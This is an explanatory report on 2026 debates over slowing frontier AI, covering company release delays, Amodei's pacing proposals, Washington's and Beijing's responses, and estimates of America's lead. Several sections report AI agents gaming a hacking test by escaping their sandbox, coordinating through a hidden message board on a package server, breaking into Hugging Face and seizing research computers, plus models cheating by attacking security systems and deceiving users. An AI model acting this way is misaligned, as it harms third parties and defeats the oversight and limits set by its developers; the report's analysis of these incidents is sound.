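OpenAI also set its own standard and judged for itself whether a model met it. In *Path to Astra* (2026), it called GPT-6 Astra its most aligned model to date. The company had given its models extremely hard hacking tasks that they could cheat on by attacking the surrounding security systems. The older GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat this way in 56% of tests, and Astra in none. But Mint reports that Britain's AI Security Institute, using different simulations, found Astra more likely than two earlier models to attack software suppliers without authorisation.

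### The limited release of Mythos

Anthropic had faced a similar decision in April 2026, when it announced Claude Mythos Preview. The model had found thousands of serious flaws in widely used software, including the major operating systems and web browsers. Fearing that attackers would use the model to find flaws too, Anthropic gave access only to selected companies and organisations, many of which maintain important software, so that they could repair flaws first.

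Z.ai said in August, about four months after Anthropic announced Mythos, that it had matched the model. The claim is somewhat doubtful, because Kimi K3 had trailed far behind the best American models in July's hacking tests. OpenAI's Astra followed in September. By November Anthropic had a successor, Mythos 5.2, which *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) lists among the company's publicly available models. Defenders thus had a head start of between four and seven months.

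The restriction cost Anthropic sales to everyone it turned away, but nobody outside the company knows how much revenue it lost. Investors did not seem to mind. Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November, and its value reached $2 trillion that day before settling at about $1.3 trillion, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

Limiting access to the AI model Mythos did not ease the race with China, because the Chinese government wanted Chinese companies to match the model whether or not they could buy it.

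### Delaying a release and slowing development

A company that delays a release can go on training more powerful models behind closed doors. The restraint of 2026 included both kinds of delay:

| Decision | What the company held back | For how long | What continued |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, April | General release of Mythos Preview | Months | Use by selected organisations |
| OpenAI, after the Hugging Face break-in | Some frontier training | Two weeks, and until 28 August for one large run | Smaller training runs under stricter controls |
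| OpenAI, August | Release of GPT-6 Astra | Just under four weeks | Internal work that met the new security rules |
| OpenAI, after an escape on 20 September | Training, testing and tool use with its most powerful models | At least several days | Sales of existing models |
| OpenAI, 28 September | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | For good | Plans for further training from the same base |
| Anthropic, November | The first stage of training its next model | At least six weeks | Smaller-scale research |

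On 20 September, an agent that OpenAI was training got past its internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot. Monitoring software raised an alarm after 15 minutes, but the run continued for roughly two and a half hours. The agent was not GPT-6.1 Astra, so cancelling that model's release would not have prevented the escape.

Delaying a release mainly reduces misuse, because it keeps the model out of criminals' reach. It does much less to prevent loss of control, which could begin inside the company. The developer can also still use the unreleased model to speed up its own research. Keeping AI systems hidden also makes mutual restraint harder to sustain, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model, so a company that only delays its releases may make competitors more suspicious.

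Anthropic's delay in November went further. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that in August the company had insisted its safety measures were solid enough that it didn't need to slow down. On 30 November Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had moved the start of training for its next model from November to January. He wrote that no incident had prompted the delay and that it would give the company time to protect its models better against theft and improve their alignment. Anthropic had also limited its own use of one frontier model and paused the general release of new ones until it had better filters against misuse. It was moving more than 100 technical employees to safety and security work.

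Neither of the two situations in Anthropic's policy obviously required any of this. The company was practising some unilateral restraint nine months after it had stopped promising to do so.

*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling a six-week pause "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But he also wrote that smaller-scale research would make up some, though far from all, of the lost time. Anthropic will keep each newly trained frontier model out of research on more capable AI for 14 days, while Amodei wants the law to require at least 60. The gap may show how long a company thinks it can hold back on its own.

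### Whether rivals simply take the market

Critics of unilateral restraint expect customers to switch to rivals. In October, customers disappointed by the loss of GPT-6.1 could buy Sonnet 5.5 instead, and Rojas thinks Anthropic's slower schedule could help OpenAI and Google win business customers. But there are no published figures for how many customers either company lost by holding back, and delays of about a month are short in a market where the leaders often overtake one another. A year-long pause would be a harder test, because staff and investors might leave as well.

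Losing customers also matters less for safety than for profits. If they move to an equally careful company, the risk stays about the same. For a dangerous ability such as hacking, the risk depends on when the first unguarded version appears, because an attacker needs only one supplier. Anthropic could delay that moment by months but could not prevent it.

### Whether other companies follow

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that responsible practices spread through a "Race to the Top". He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which Anthropic practices attracted them, and reports that those companies then become much more interested in those practices.

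There is some evidence for this beyond his own account. OpenAI's restrictions on Astra's hacking abilities resembled the earlier ones on Mythos. OpenAI also copied Anthropic's pledge to let outside evaluators work inside the company with the same access as employees, although neither has given them quite that much access in practice, according to thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. According to GovAI, company safety frameworks provided a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. Laws matter more than imitation because they also bind companies that would never have adopted such measures voluntarily.

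The practices that have spread are mostly testing, reporting and staged access, which require a company to give up relatively little. The promise to pause did not last even at Anthropic. It is also unclear whether Anthropic's delay in November was a response to OpenAI's in August, since both companies had seen AI agents escape from tests that summer.

Amodei acknowledges that a company has more influence over its rivals when it leads, but that staying in the lead speeds everyone up. The blogger thezvi concludes that Anthropic is drawing its rivals into two races, one towards safer practices and one towards superintelligence. thezvi also believes that even the safest practices in the industry are inadequate. If so, the safer practices do not make up for the faster race to superintelligence.

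### Whether holding back is marketing

A company that calls its model too dangerous to release also advertises the model's power. OpenAI's post on Astra's safeguards mentioned the model's perfect score on a hacking benchmark, and two days later the company launched Astra with the words "Welcome to the AGI era". OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public that summer. Amodei announced the training delay 11 days after Anthropic's shares began trading.

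The cancellation of GPT-6.1 does not fit this explanation well. OpenAI announced just before its annual developer conference that its newest model deceived people more than the previous one had. Amodei described Anthropic's delays as "costly", though he runs the company and has an interest in saying so.

A company can be sincere about caution and also benefit from it. If customers and recruits reward careful developers, the Race to the Top is working as Amodei hopes. But they can reward only the caution they can see, so a company has more to gain from a well-publicised release delay than from slowing its internal research. Outsiders can check that a model is not on sale, but they cannot check that a training run has not started. In an interview with Fortune (2026), Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, called the summer's slowdowns a good first step, but wanted every frontier developer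 to pace its work predictably and verifiably instead of making ad hoc decisions.

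## The 2026 proposal to slow AI and the answers from Washington and Beijing

In September 2026 Dario Amodei asked competing AI companies to agree to slow down and asked the US government to hold them to it. Such an agreement would probably need government enforcement to work. But the administration had spent 20 months removing or opposing rules on AI, often on the grounds that they would help China.

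### Deregulation to beat China

On his first day in office, in January 2025, President Trump revoked an order by President Biden that made developers of the most powerful models report their safety tests to the government. The next month Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future, as Alberto recalls in *How Anthropic Courted Trump*. In June the Commerce Department dropped "safety" from the name of its AI Safety Institute, renaming it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

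The administration gave its reasons in the AI Action Plan of July 2025. The plan argued that the country with the largest AI ecosystem will set the world's standards and gain the economic and military benefits. It also argued that because private companies build that ecosystem, the government should remove obstacles to their work, including regulation and slow permits for data centres. The plan called for research on how to interpret and control AI systems, and for government tests of frontier models for national security risks, but it made no provision for slowing development if that work fell behind.

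The size of the American technology ecosystem depends mainly on how many people and companies use it. That is a good reason to oppose rules that would keep AI out of hospitals or factories, but a weaker reason to oppose slowing only the training of the most advanced models, because existing products would stay on sale.

The administration and its allies also tried to stop the states from regulating AI. In 2025 Republicans in Congress proposed a ten-year ban on state AI rules, and a Senate committee tied it to federal money for broadband. Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues* lists opponents including the Republican Marjorie Taylor Greene, the Democrat Elizabeth Warren and 260 state lawmakers, half of them Republican. The Senate rejected the ban 99 to 1. In December Trump signed an order to challenge state AI laws in court instead.

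Two months later the White House said it was "categorically opposed" to a Utah bill that would have required developers with at least $500 million in annual revenue to publish plans for dealing with catastrophic risks and dangers to children. According to Transformer's *The White House’s risky war on the Utah AI bill*, a Republican had sponsored the bill, and AI companies did not seem worried about it. Publishing a plan would hardly have slowed developers, so competition with China does not explain the White House's opposition very well. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to write its approach into law, because the next president can revoke an executive order, as treeofwoe (2026) notes in *Understanding America’s AI Action Plan, Part II*.

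Anthropic's Mythos, a model skilled at hacking, softened this position. In May 2026 the New York Times reported that the administration was considering a formal government review of new models before release. Trump put off signing the order for the review because he "didn't like certain aspects" of it, and the White House made the review voluntary. The newspaper also linked the change to David Sacks's departure as Trump's AI adviser and to growing public worry about AI in both parties, but Alberto considers Mythos the real cause. In June the Commerce Department suspended Anthropic's Fable 5. The administration was evidently willing to act against a specific danger once it saw one, but it did not want to impose binding rules on the industry in advance.

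### The break-in at Hugging Face

That summer OpenAI's agents escaped from a test of their hacking skills. The company gave its account on 26 August in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and in a longer technical report. The test, called ExploitGym, requires an agent to break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden string of text. Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer that was supposed to have no internet access. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI had switched off the safeguards it uses in its products. The agents could still reach an internal server that supplied software packages, and they escaped through it.

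The technical report by OpenAI gives the sequence of events:

| 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 12–26 May | Left notes for one another on the package server during training, turning it into a message board, and used it to help them get onto the internet | An internal team noticed some of this, but its importance was not clear to the leaders who handled security incidents |
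| 26–27 June | Took administrator control of the server | Staff investigated an alert and traced it to the test, but advised that there was no need to stop |
| 4–7 July | Overloaded the server until it failed | Took the server offline, closed the gaps it had found and resumed hacking tests |
| 8–13 July | Built a new message board, got back online, found login credentials that Hugging Face users had exposed, and broke into the company's systems | Did not detect the break-in |
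| 13–19 July | Took control of a cluster of OpenAI's own research computers | Investigated an alert on 19 July and began to shut down the test |

Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, before anyone had traced it to OpenAI. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether its data was safe. OpenAI connected the two investigations on 20 July and publicly admitted its part a day later. By then the agents had run code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private collections of code. On 25 July OpenAI stopped all training and use of the unreleased research model behind most of the attack. GPT-5.6 Sol, a released OpenAI model, had played a smaller part.

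OpenAI concluded that the agents broke in to look for answers to their test. This is an extreme form of reward hacking, in which a model finds an unintended way to score well. None of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Most of the agents had already worked out the hidden text by cheating, but they kept going because they believed the scoring program would also check how they had found it. The program did not check this, so the attack did not improve their scores. One agent reasoned that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized", but put its goal first.

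OpenAI describes the incident as an outlier. It later found that a model's tendency to attack infrastructure during the test can fall more than 100-fold when the model runs with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software. That is reassuring about products on sale. But developers often run new models without those safeguards to train them and measure their abilities, and OpenAI never intended to release the model that did most of the damage. Staff also saw signs of trouble three times before the break-in. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company missed some of these signs and failed to act on others.

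### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

On 28 July, a week after OpenAI's admission, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier". More than 1,200 people signed it, including senior executives, according to Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026). They wanted Washington to back international work on ways to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", meaning the use of AI to build more advanced AI. The signatories asked for the ability to slow down if it became necessary, though 6abc's *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) treated the statement as a demand to slow down at once.

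OpenAI endorsed the idea in similar terms. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by thezvi, quotes a company statement saying it believed the world would need to pace AI "at some point in the future". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the break-in was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally". He told a podcast that developers might have to slow down to give society time to "harden" against new capabilities, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). People who want to slow down together, and fear only doing so alone, face something closer to a trust dilemma than a prisoner's dilemma.

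Fist, Khan and colleagues at the Institute for Progress, a think tank, are less sure that a slowdown would do more good than harm. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, they accept that AI is on its way to automating AI research, but they think it less clear how much this will speed up progress or how dangerous it will be. They also worry that a government might regulate badly. They therefore want the government to define in advance when automated research becomes too risky. If a company crossed that line, the government would give it incentives to move staff and compute from the riskiest research to safety work or to spreading the benefits of existing AI.

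### Amodei's three steps

On 8 September the researcher Jacob Coxon announced that he had resigned from Anthropic. He wrote that AI's developers sincerely think it could wipe out humanity this decade. Four days later Amodei (2026) published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Earlier that year he had called even a substantial slowdown "fundamentally untenable", because authoritarian countries would carry on.

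Amodei gave two reasons for changing his mind. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the start of the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second was that the Hugging Face break-in had shown what a badly aligned group of agents would do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Anthropic had had similar but less severe incidents. He argued that a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because models then were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. He said an extra year or two of alignment research on current models could now "greatly reduce the risk".

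Amodei's plan begins with embedded evaluators. Each frontier company would give outsiders employee-level access, including desks, badges and laptops, so that they could report incidents and check both the finished models and how the company trains them. He suggested METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Anthropic committed to this step regardless of what its rivals did, and Altman promised the same within a day. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can sustain a joint slowdown more easily when they learn quickly about each other's hidden AI models, so embedded evaluators could make later agreements possible.

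In the next step, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits to "unchecked" progress. American antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors, so Amodei wanted the government to mediate the talks or at least allow them. The last step is to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as anyone can verify their compliance. According to TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development*, he considered a worldwide agreement to pause unlikely and admitted that it would be hard to give an international standards body "real teeth".

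Amodei supported pacing only on the condition that the United States kept its lead, and he wanted democracies to keep their advantage over autocracies "as large as possible". He asked Washington to stop selling advanced chips and chip-making equipment to China, crack down on smuggling, block China's remote access to foreign data centres and punish distillation. Anthropic had argued earlier in 2026 that democracies must lead in AI and should avoid making it easier for China to catch up.

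### Loss of control and the American lead

Warning about loss of control, which would harm the winner of a race too, is consistent with insisting on staying ahead if the leader uses its lead for safety. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a larger lead allows the leader to take more precautions without tempting its rival to overtake. Amodei similarly writes that the lead gives democracies "breathing room".

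Slowing down would reduce the democracies' lead over China, and Amodei has argued that they can slow down only by as much as that lead. He hopes for an extra year or two, but CAISI estimated in the spring of 2026 that China was about eight months behind. By that reasoning, the lead alone would not give them even one year. His plan therefore also needs to slow China down, and he suggests doing so through either curbs on chips and distillation or an agreement with Beijing.

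Chip curbs and an agreement with Beijing may get in each other's way. Curbs that Beijing regards as hostile make it less likely to sign an agreement and more determined to build its own chips. They could also increase what Armstrong and colleagues call enmity, which cancels out the benefit of a longer lead. But Fist and colleagues argue that a longer lead would give the United States more leverage in negotiations. That leverage is useful only if Washington is prepared to relax the curbs in return for Chinese restraint, and there is no obvious point at which it would do so if its policy is to keep the lead as large as possible.

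Amodei told CBS News that the "toughest dilemma" was what to do if China and other adversaries did not slow down. His answer also suits Anthropic, which competes with Chinese companies.

### The proposals for a law

The September essay was vague about legislation. Amodei published a more detailed outline on 30 November. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* summarises its five parts:

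- companies would have to assess the risks before training advanced models or using them internally
- independent testers would examine the models, and the government could block unsafe ones
- every frontier company would have embedded evaluators
- a company might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to build a more advanced one
- companies would have to meet safety thresholds before advancing further.

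The waiting period is the part of the proposal most directly aimed at an intelligence explosion. If a company needs six months to build a new model with the full help of the previous one, a wait of 60 to 90 days would lengthen the cycle by a third to a half. The real delay would be shorter, because staff could start work with older models during the wait. A fixed wait has a larger proportional effect as development speeds up, and would at least double a two-month cycle.

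thezvi, who supports much of the outline, doubts that risk assessments would restrain a company that wanted to get round them. thezvi notes that Anthropic itself wrote one safety framework to comply with a Californian law and kept another as its real policy. The power to block a model is harder to evade, provided that the testers are competent and the government is willing to use it.

An earlier draft bill had damaged Anthropic's credibility on this subject. The company had shown it to a few congressional offices, and journalists obtained it after the September essay. The bill would have let the Commerce Department, with support from an independent evaluator, ask a federal court to block a dangerous model. But it would also have overridden some state laws on AI safety, and in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* thezvi argues that it offered too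 weak a federal standard in return. Anthropic said it would revise that part. By November Amodei wanted federal law mainly to set a minimum standard, with states free to go further.

In the same essay, Amodei still rejected a pause, calling it "both infeasible and undesirable". He wrote that he believes AI can be built safely, and that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

### Trump's answer

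Trump answered the September essay within hours. "We're leading China in AI," he told reporters in Ireland, and he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins". He said "we could put guardrails", but that "very negative forces" were warning of things that would not happen, according to Business Day's *Trump dismisses ‘very negative forces’ warning over AI risks* (2026). The next day he wrote online that the government already had "tremendous" criminal and regulatory power over the companies. He also described a "sick conspiracy" against AI and data centres and said "the only one that is happy about it is China", according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Says US Already Has The Power To Rein In AI Firms*.

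The serious argument for this position is that if AI brings lasting military and economic power, a country that gives up part of its lead may never get it back, whereas it can tighten its safety rules later. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent similarly fears that another country will set the global standard. A government that can already suspend a dangerous model, as the Commerce Department did with Fable 5, may also see no need for general limits that would slow down safe models. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, thought Trump's instincts were right.

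But "whoever wins AI wins" is true only if the winner can control what it has built, which Amodei doubts. Safety rules can wait only if a serious failure would leave time to write them. Existing powers also work best against products on sale and harm already done. The agents that attacked Hugging Face ran mainly on a model that OpenAI had never offered to anyone, and the company took more than a week to notice the break-in. Trump also had political reasons to defend the industry, since he had championed its data centres and faced midterm elections in November.

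Some Republicans did not entirely agree with Trump. Senator Ted Cruz, who had favored light regulation to help the US beat China, discussed legislation on AI's "catastrophic risks". Representative Anna Paulina Luna urged House Speaker Mike Johnson to call a special session on AI, according to Mint's *Trump dismisses concerns over growing AI risks, rejects call to slow development*. But Congress was divided and unlikely to pass major safety laws until something went badly wrong, according to Garekar (2026) in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*.

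### "So just do it"

David Sacks, by then chair of the president's council of science advisers, instead wrote on 13 September, "People may be surprised by my response: go ahead." Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026) quotes his post. He argued that OpenAI and Anthropic lead the field, so they can slow it down themselves without anyone's permission. If they insist on their preferred rules first, he said, they are attempting regulatory capture, that is, bending regulation to their own advantage. He also said METR was not independent because it had ties to Anthropic's investors and staff.

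Sacks was right that both companies were free to slow their own work and had selfish reasons to do so. Both later did slow down to some extent. Customers dislike models that behave unpredictably, and a company whose model enabled a damaging cyberattack could face enormous lawsuits. These incentives help explain why the break-in slowed OpenAI, even though a limited disaster does not slow a race in Tan's model. Tan assumes that a disaster hurts both sides equally, but much of the cost of an escaped agent falls on the company that let it escape.

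His advice doesn't work for joint action. The easiest way to avoid building superintelligence, he told the two companies, "is for you to agree not to build it", but in the same post he accused them of wanting to form a cartel. Antitrust law might forbid two dominant competitors from agreeing to hold back a product, which is why Amodei wanted the government involved. Such an agreement also wouldn't restrain Google and Meta, which are not far behind.

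Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) gives the commercial side of the accusation. A large company can pay for audits that a start-up cannot afford, while liability for harm grows with what a product does and so would cost Anthropic more. The article notes that Amodei's September essay did not mention product liability, but in November he wrote that a company should remain liable for harm it causes through carelessness even if it complies with every AI law. Townhall's example of a threatened competitor, Meta, is also weak, because Meta by its own figures made more than $60 billion in profit the year before and could pay for any audit. Meta has more reason to fear rules against publishing model weights.

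The political scientist Dave Karpf distrusts Amodei's plan for the opposite reason. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that competition for profit makes AI more dangerous, but thinks an industry racing for investors' money cannot police itself. He points out that Anthropic was winning that race and telling investors about a potential market of $30 trillion. Amodei compares embedded evaluators with the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Karpf (2026) replies in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that bankers heed those supervisors because the government can impose serious penalties, which METR cannot do.

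The objections of Sacks and Karpf are stronger against a system in which companies choose their own inspectors than against one in which a public body appoints and pays the inspectors and acts on their findings. Amodei's November outline moved some way towards the second system by giving the government the power to block models.

### Those who want AI to stop

Some politicians thought Amodei had asked for too little. Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman from California, called for a ban on AI that improves itself and for criminal penalties when AI breaks the law, according to The Tribune's *It doesn't go nearly far enough* (2026). His colleague Ted Lieu asked Amodei to certify that Anthropic could always turn its models off. After the November essay, Representative Greg Casar promoted a bill he had written with Senator Bernie Sanders that would permanently outlaw superintelligence.

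Their case rests on doubt that anyone knows how to build such systems safely. If nobody does, slowing down only delays the disaster unless researchers find a method in the extra time. Amodei promises to stop if safety proves impossible, but as thezvi points out, he does not explain why he thinks Anthropic can build superintelligence safely or how it would find out that it could not. Anthropic would also have a financial incentive to conclude that it could, because its revenue would depend on that conclusion.

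An American ban would bind only companies under American law, so it makes the question of China even more pressing than pacing does. Most campaigners have an answer to it, and Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* quotes Pause AI, one of the most radical groups, as asking mainly for an international treaty that China would also sign. thezvi would like Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included everyone. If he would, he disagrees with these campaigners mainly about whether such a treaty is possible; otherwise, they disagree about how dangerous the technology is.

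### Beijing's answer

China's commerce ministry called the September essay "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI", as Stan (2026) reports in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*. The ministry was replying officially to a businessman's blog post whose main proposal the American president had just rejected.

The state-backed newspaper Global Times published comments from several Chinese critics. Xiang Ligang, a technology policy commentator, said that Amodei admits he will eventually need China's cooperation but wants to hold China back in the meantime. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University noted that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-weight models. Liu Shaoshan, a robotics researcher in Shenzhen, said that once people describe AI as deciding national security and the future of civilisation, an AI company becomes "strategic infrastructure"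 rather than an ordinary business. The Communist Party's main newspaper ran the same report under the headline *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026).

Xiang's objection matters most for the prospects of mutual restraint. If restraint keeps China permanently behind, with fewer chips and no say over the pace, Beijing may prefer to race even if it takes the danger seriously. Some American critics see the same problem. In *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*, Shultz (2026) wrote that Amodei denies wanting an AI Cold War while arguing for one.

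In an editorial, the Global Times also used Amodei's own warning to argue against him, saying that excluding China would "significantly increase the trial-and-error costs and risks of loss of control", according to NDTV's *Chinese Media Slams Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call As "Cold War Playbook"*. That is plausible if exclusion stops developers from sharing what they learn about failures. But chip curbs do not stop anyone from sharing safety research, and Chinese companies publish less about their own safety tests than American ones do. China's government also has an interest in buying the best chips, whatever the effect on safety.

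These replies dealt mainly with the curbs and much less with pacing. The foreign ministry also called for cooperation instead of confrontation and rejected attempts to restrict China's technology. Beijing could therefore still discuss a slowdown on more equal terms, but its answers did not commit it to one.

The Russian state outlet Sputnik repeated the Chinese criticism under the headline *Anthropic CEO's China AI Curbs Draw Criticism as 'Hostile' and 'Groundless'* (2026). In *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China*, Hsiao (2026) reports that European governments said halting AI was not an option. Amodei had not proposed to halt it.

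### The White House accord

On 29 September, just over two weeks after denouncing a conspiracy against AI, Trump signed voluntary commitments with AI companies, called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The name is misleading because the administration now uses "Super Intelligence" to mean any kind of AI. Amodei wrote in November that the accord advocated industry-wide steps similar to his embedded evaluators.

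The first deadlines came on 3 December, when, according to Reuters, the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors.

As with the review of new models in the spring, Trump accepted oversight once it was voluntary. None of the deadlines limits how fast a company may develop AI or requires it to delay a model. They amount to restraint only if they lead companies to take precautions they would otherwise have skipped. Anthropic and OpenAI already had safety teams and had begun to admit outside evaluators, so they may not have to change much. The accord could matter more for Meta and for SpaceX, which owns xAI, because both scored far below the leaders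 in the Future of Life Institute's index. Raising the standards of the least careful companies would do more to counter the unilateralist's curse than slightly raising those of the most careful.

Auditors could also help make a real slowdown possible, since no company will hold back for long if it cannot tell whether its rivals are doing the same. To do this, auditors would have to examine unreleased models and share their findings with someone outside the company. A company that chooses and pays its own auditor has little reason to insist on either.

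## How much of its lead the United States would lose by slowing down

A lead over China makes AI safer only if American companies give up some of it to work on safety. Leopold Aschenbrenner assumed in 2024 that they would. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026) describes how companies with months to spare could move computing power from building more capable AI to alignment and security research. But a country that fears its rival may never feel far enough ahead to do this.

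Qian found nobody in Washington who could say how large a lead is enough, and thinks the problem is largely psychological. Tests keep showing that Chinese models are behind, but people worry that China's other strengths will soon close the gap. Qian argues that these strengths would matter little for as long as a slowdown might last. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States but lacks the advanced chips to make full use of it for AI. It has many talented researchers, but 87 of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019 were still at one in 2025.

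Anthropic argues that the United States and its allies could lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months by tightening chip controls and stopping distillation. Both measures would also hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors. Whether that lead would be enough depends on how quickly a slowdown would use it up.

### How far behind China is

The research group Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into one score for each model, then measures how much earlier an American model reached the score of the best Chinese one. Epoch AI puts the average gap at seven months, with a range of four to 14. Some of this variation is noise, because companies release models at irregular intervals and the scores are imprecise. In December 2025 OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro scored 152 and DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 145, each with a margin of error of roughly three to five points.

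Other estimates range more widely. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* says that the gap shrank from 12 to 14 months to two or three while Washington was tightening its export controls. If so, the controls achieved little and the United States has almost no time to spare. But the estimates depend heavily on the choice of tests. CAISI found that DeepSeek was two months behind on the tests DeepSeek had selected, rather than eight. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* reports that Moonshot claimed Kimi K3 was comparable to the best American models, while American and British testers put it closer to six months behind in hacking skills.

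Epoch AI dates models by their public release, which probably understates the American lead. OpenAI and Anthropic often keep their best models in-house for months, whereas Chinese companies seem to release theirs quickly. An article in the newsletter ChinaTalk on how an American slowdown would affect Chinese AI adds two months to the gap to account for this, which would make the true gap about nine months. The two months are the writer's personal estimate.

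All these figures describe the past. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 distinguishes between how long ago the leader was at the follower's current level and how long the follower will take to reach the leader's current level. The two periods are equal only if the follower advances as fast as the leader did. If Chinese companies moved at half that speed, they would need 14 months to close a seven-month gap, even if American companies stopped completely.

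tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, therefore ask what the gap would be if the United States slowed down. They separate what China can do with its own chips, talent and data from what it gets from the United States through distillation, smuggled chips, espionage and other means. An American slowdown would reduce some of this help, but it would not directly affect what China does for itself.

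### From computing power to months

The Institute for Progress (IFP), which published the report by Fist and colleagues, has tried to measure how much China gains from distillation. According to ChinaTalk, IFP starts from the estimate that the top American companies have about 16 times as much computing power for AI as the top Chinese ones, even counting what the Chinese companies rent abroad. Based on how capabilities have risen with computing power, that advantage should produce a lead of about 13 months. IFP then estimates, from rather scarce evidence, that distillation cuts this lead by about 6.5 months.

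The remaining 6.5 months are close to the gap that Epoch AI measures. But *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) reports that IFP based its calculation on Epoch AI's index. If so, the match is not independent confirmation.

These figures allow a rough estimate of what a slowdown would cost, although the arithmetic that follows is not IFP's own. Sixteen is four doublings, so each doubling of computing power is worth 13/4 = 3.25 months. If American companies have *R* times as much computing power as Chinese ones, their lead before distillation is

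3.25 × log₂ *R* months.

Halving American computing power would reduce *R* from 16 to 8 and the lead before distillation from 13 months to 9.75. The lead that remains after distillation depends on whether copying always recovers half of the gap or always recovers 6.5 months:

| American computing power | Lead without distillation | Lead if distillation recovers half | Lead if distillation recovers 6.5 months |
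|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged (16 times China's) | 13 months | 6.5 months | 6.5 months |
| Halved (8 times) | 9.75 months | 4.9 months | 3.25 months |
| Quartered (4 times) | 6.5 months | 3.25 months | None |

The follower probably gains less from copying as the gap narrows, because it has less left to learn. If so, halving American computing power would shorten the United States' lead by between 1.6 and 3.25 months.

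That loss seems acceptable, but halving computing power would delay the most advanced American models by only 3.25 months, and Dario Amodei hopes to gain an extra year or two for alignment research. A 12-month delay would require cutting American computing power to about a thirteenth of its present level, which would shrink the lead before distillation to one month. The formula therefore supports a slowdown of a few months but not of a year, unless China slowed down too. If companies spent the freed computing power on safety research, they would also make faster progress on safety, a benefit the formula leaves out.

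The calculation assumes that past trends continue and that each doubling of computing power has the same effect at every scale. It also assumes a single cut, after which computing power grows at the same rate in both countries. A fixed limit on American computing power would reduce the lead far more, because the lead before distillation would shrink by another 3.25 months each time China doubled its own computing power.

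Other estimates suggest that the lead gained from each doubling of computing power is uncertain. The AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* expects five times the computing power to give a lead of three to six months. The formula gives 7.5 months before distillation and about 3.8 if distillation recovers half, which is within that range. Fist and colleagues start from a smaller computing advantage than the one used here, about ten times, perhaps because they compare whole countries rather than leading companies. But they put the present lead at eight months and think that ending distillation would add about seven more. That makes each doubling worth about 4.5 months instead of 3.25, so the United States would lose more months by slowing down, but it would also start with a longer lead.

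### Two ways to slow down

ChinaTalk considers two policies. The government could limit what companies use to develop AI, such as computing power or AI that automates AI research. Or it could let companies keep developing models but make them wait longer before releasing any, to allow more time for safety tests.

Limits on development would shrink the United States' lead but, according to ChinaTalk, probably not eliminate it. Delaying releases would probably preserve the lead and might even lengthen it, because Chinese companies would have fewer new models to learn from. If distillation and similar methods speed China up by six months, delaying every American release by an extra six months would roughly cancel that gain.

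Suppose that Chinese models are seven months behind released American models and nine months behind the best unreleased ones. Suppose American companies then started holding each model back for six more months, but developed new ones as fast as before. If Chinese companies did not slow down, they would still be nine months behind the best unreleased American models, but only one month behind the released ones. If their progress depended entirely on released American models, they would eventually fall back to seven months behind those and 15 months behind the best unreleased ones.

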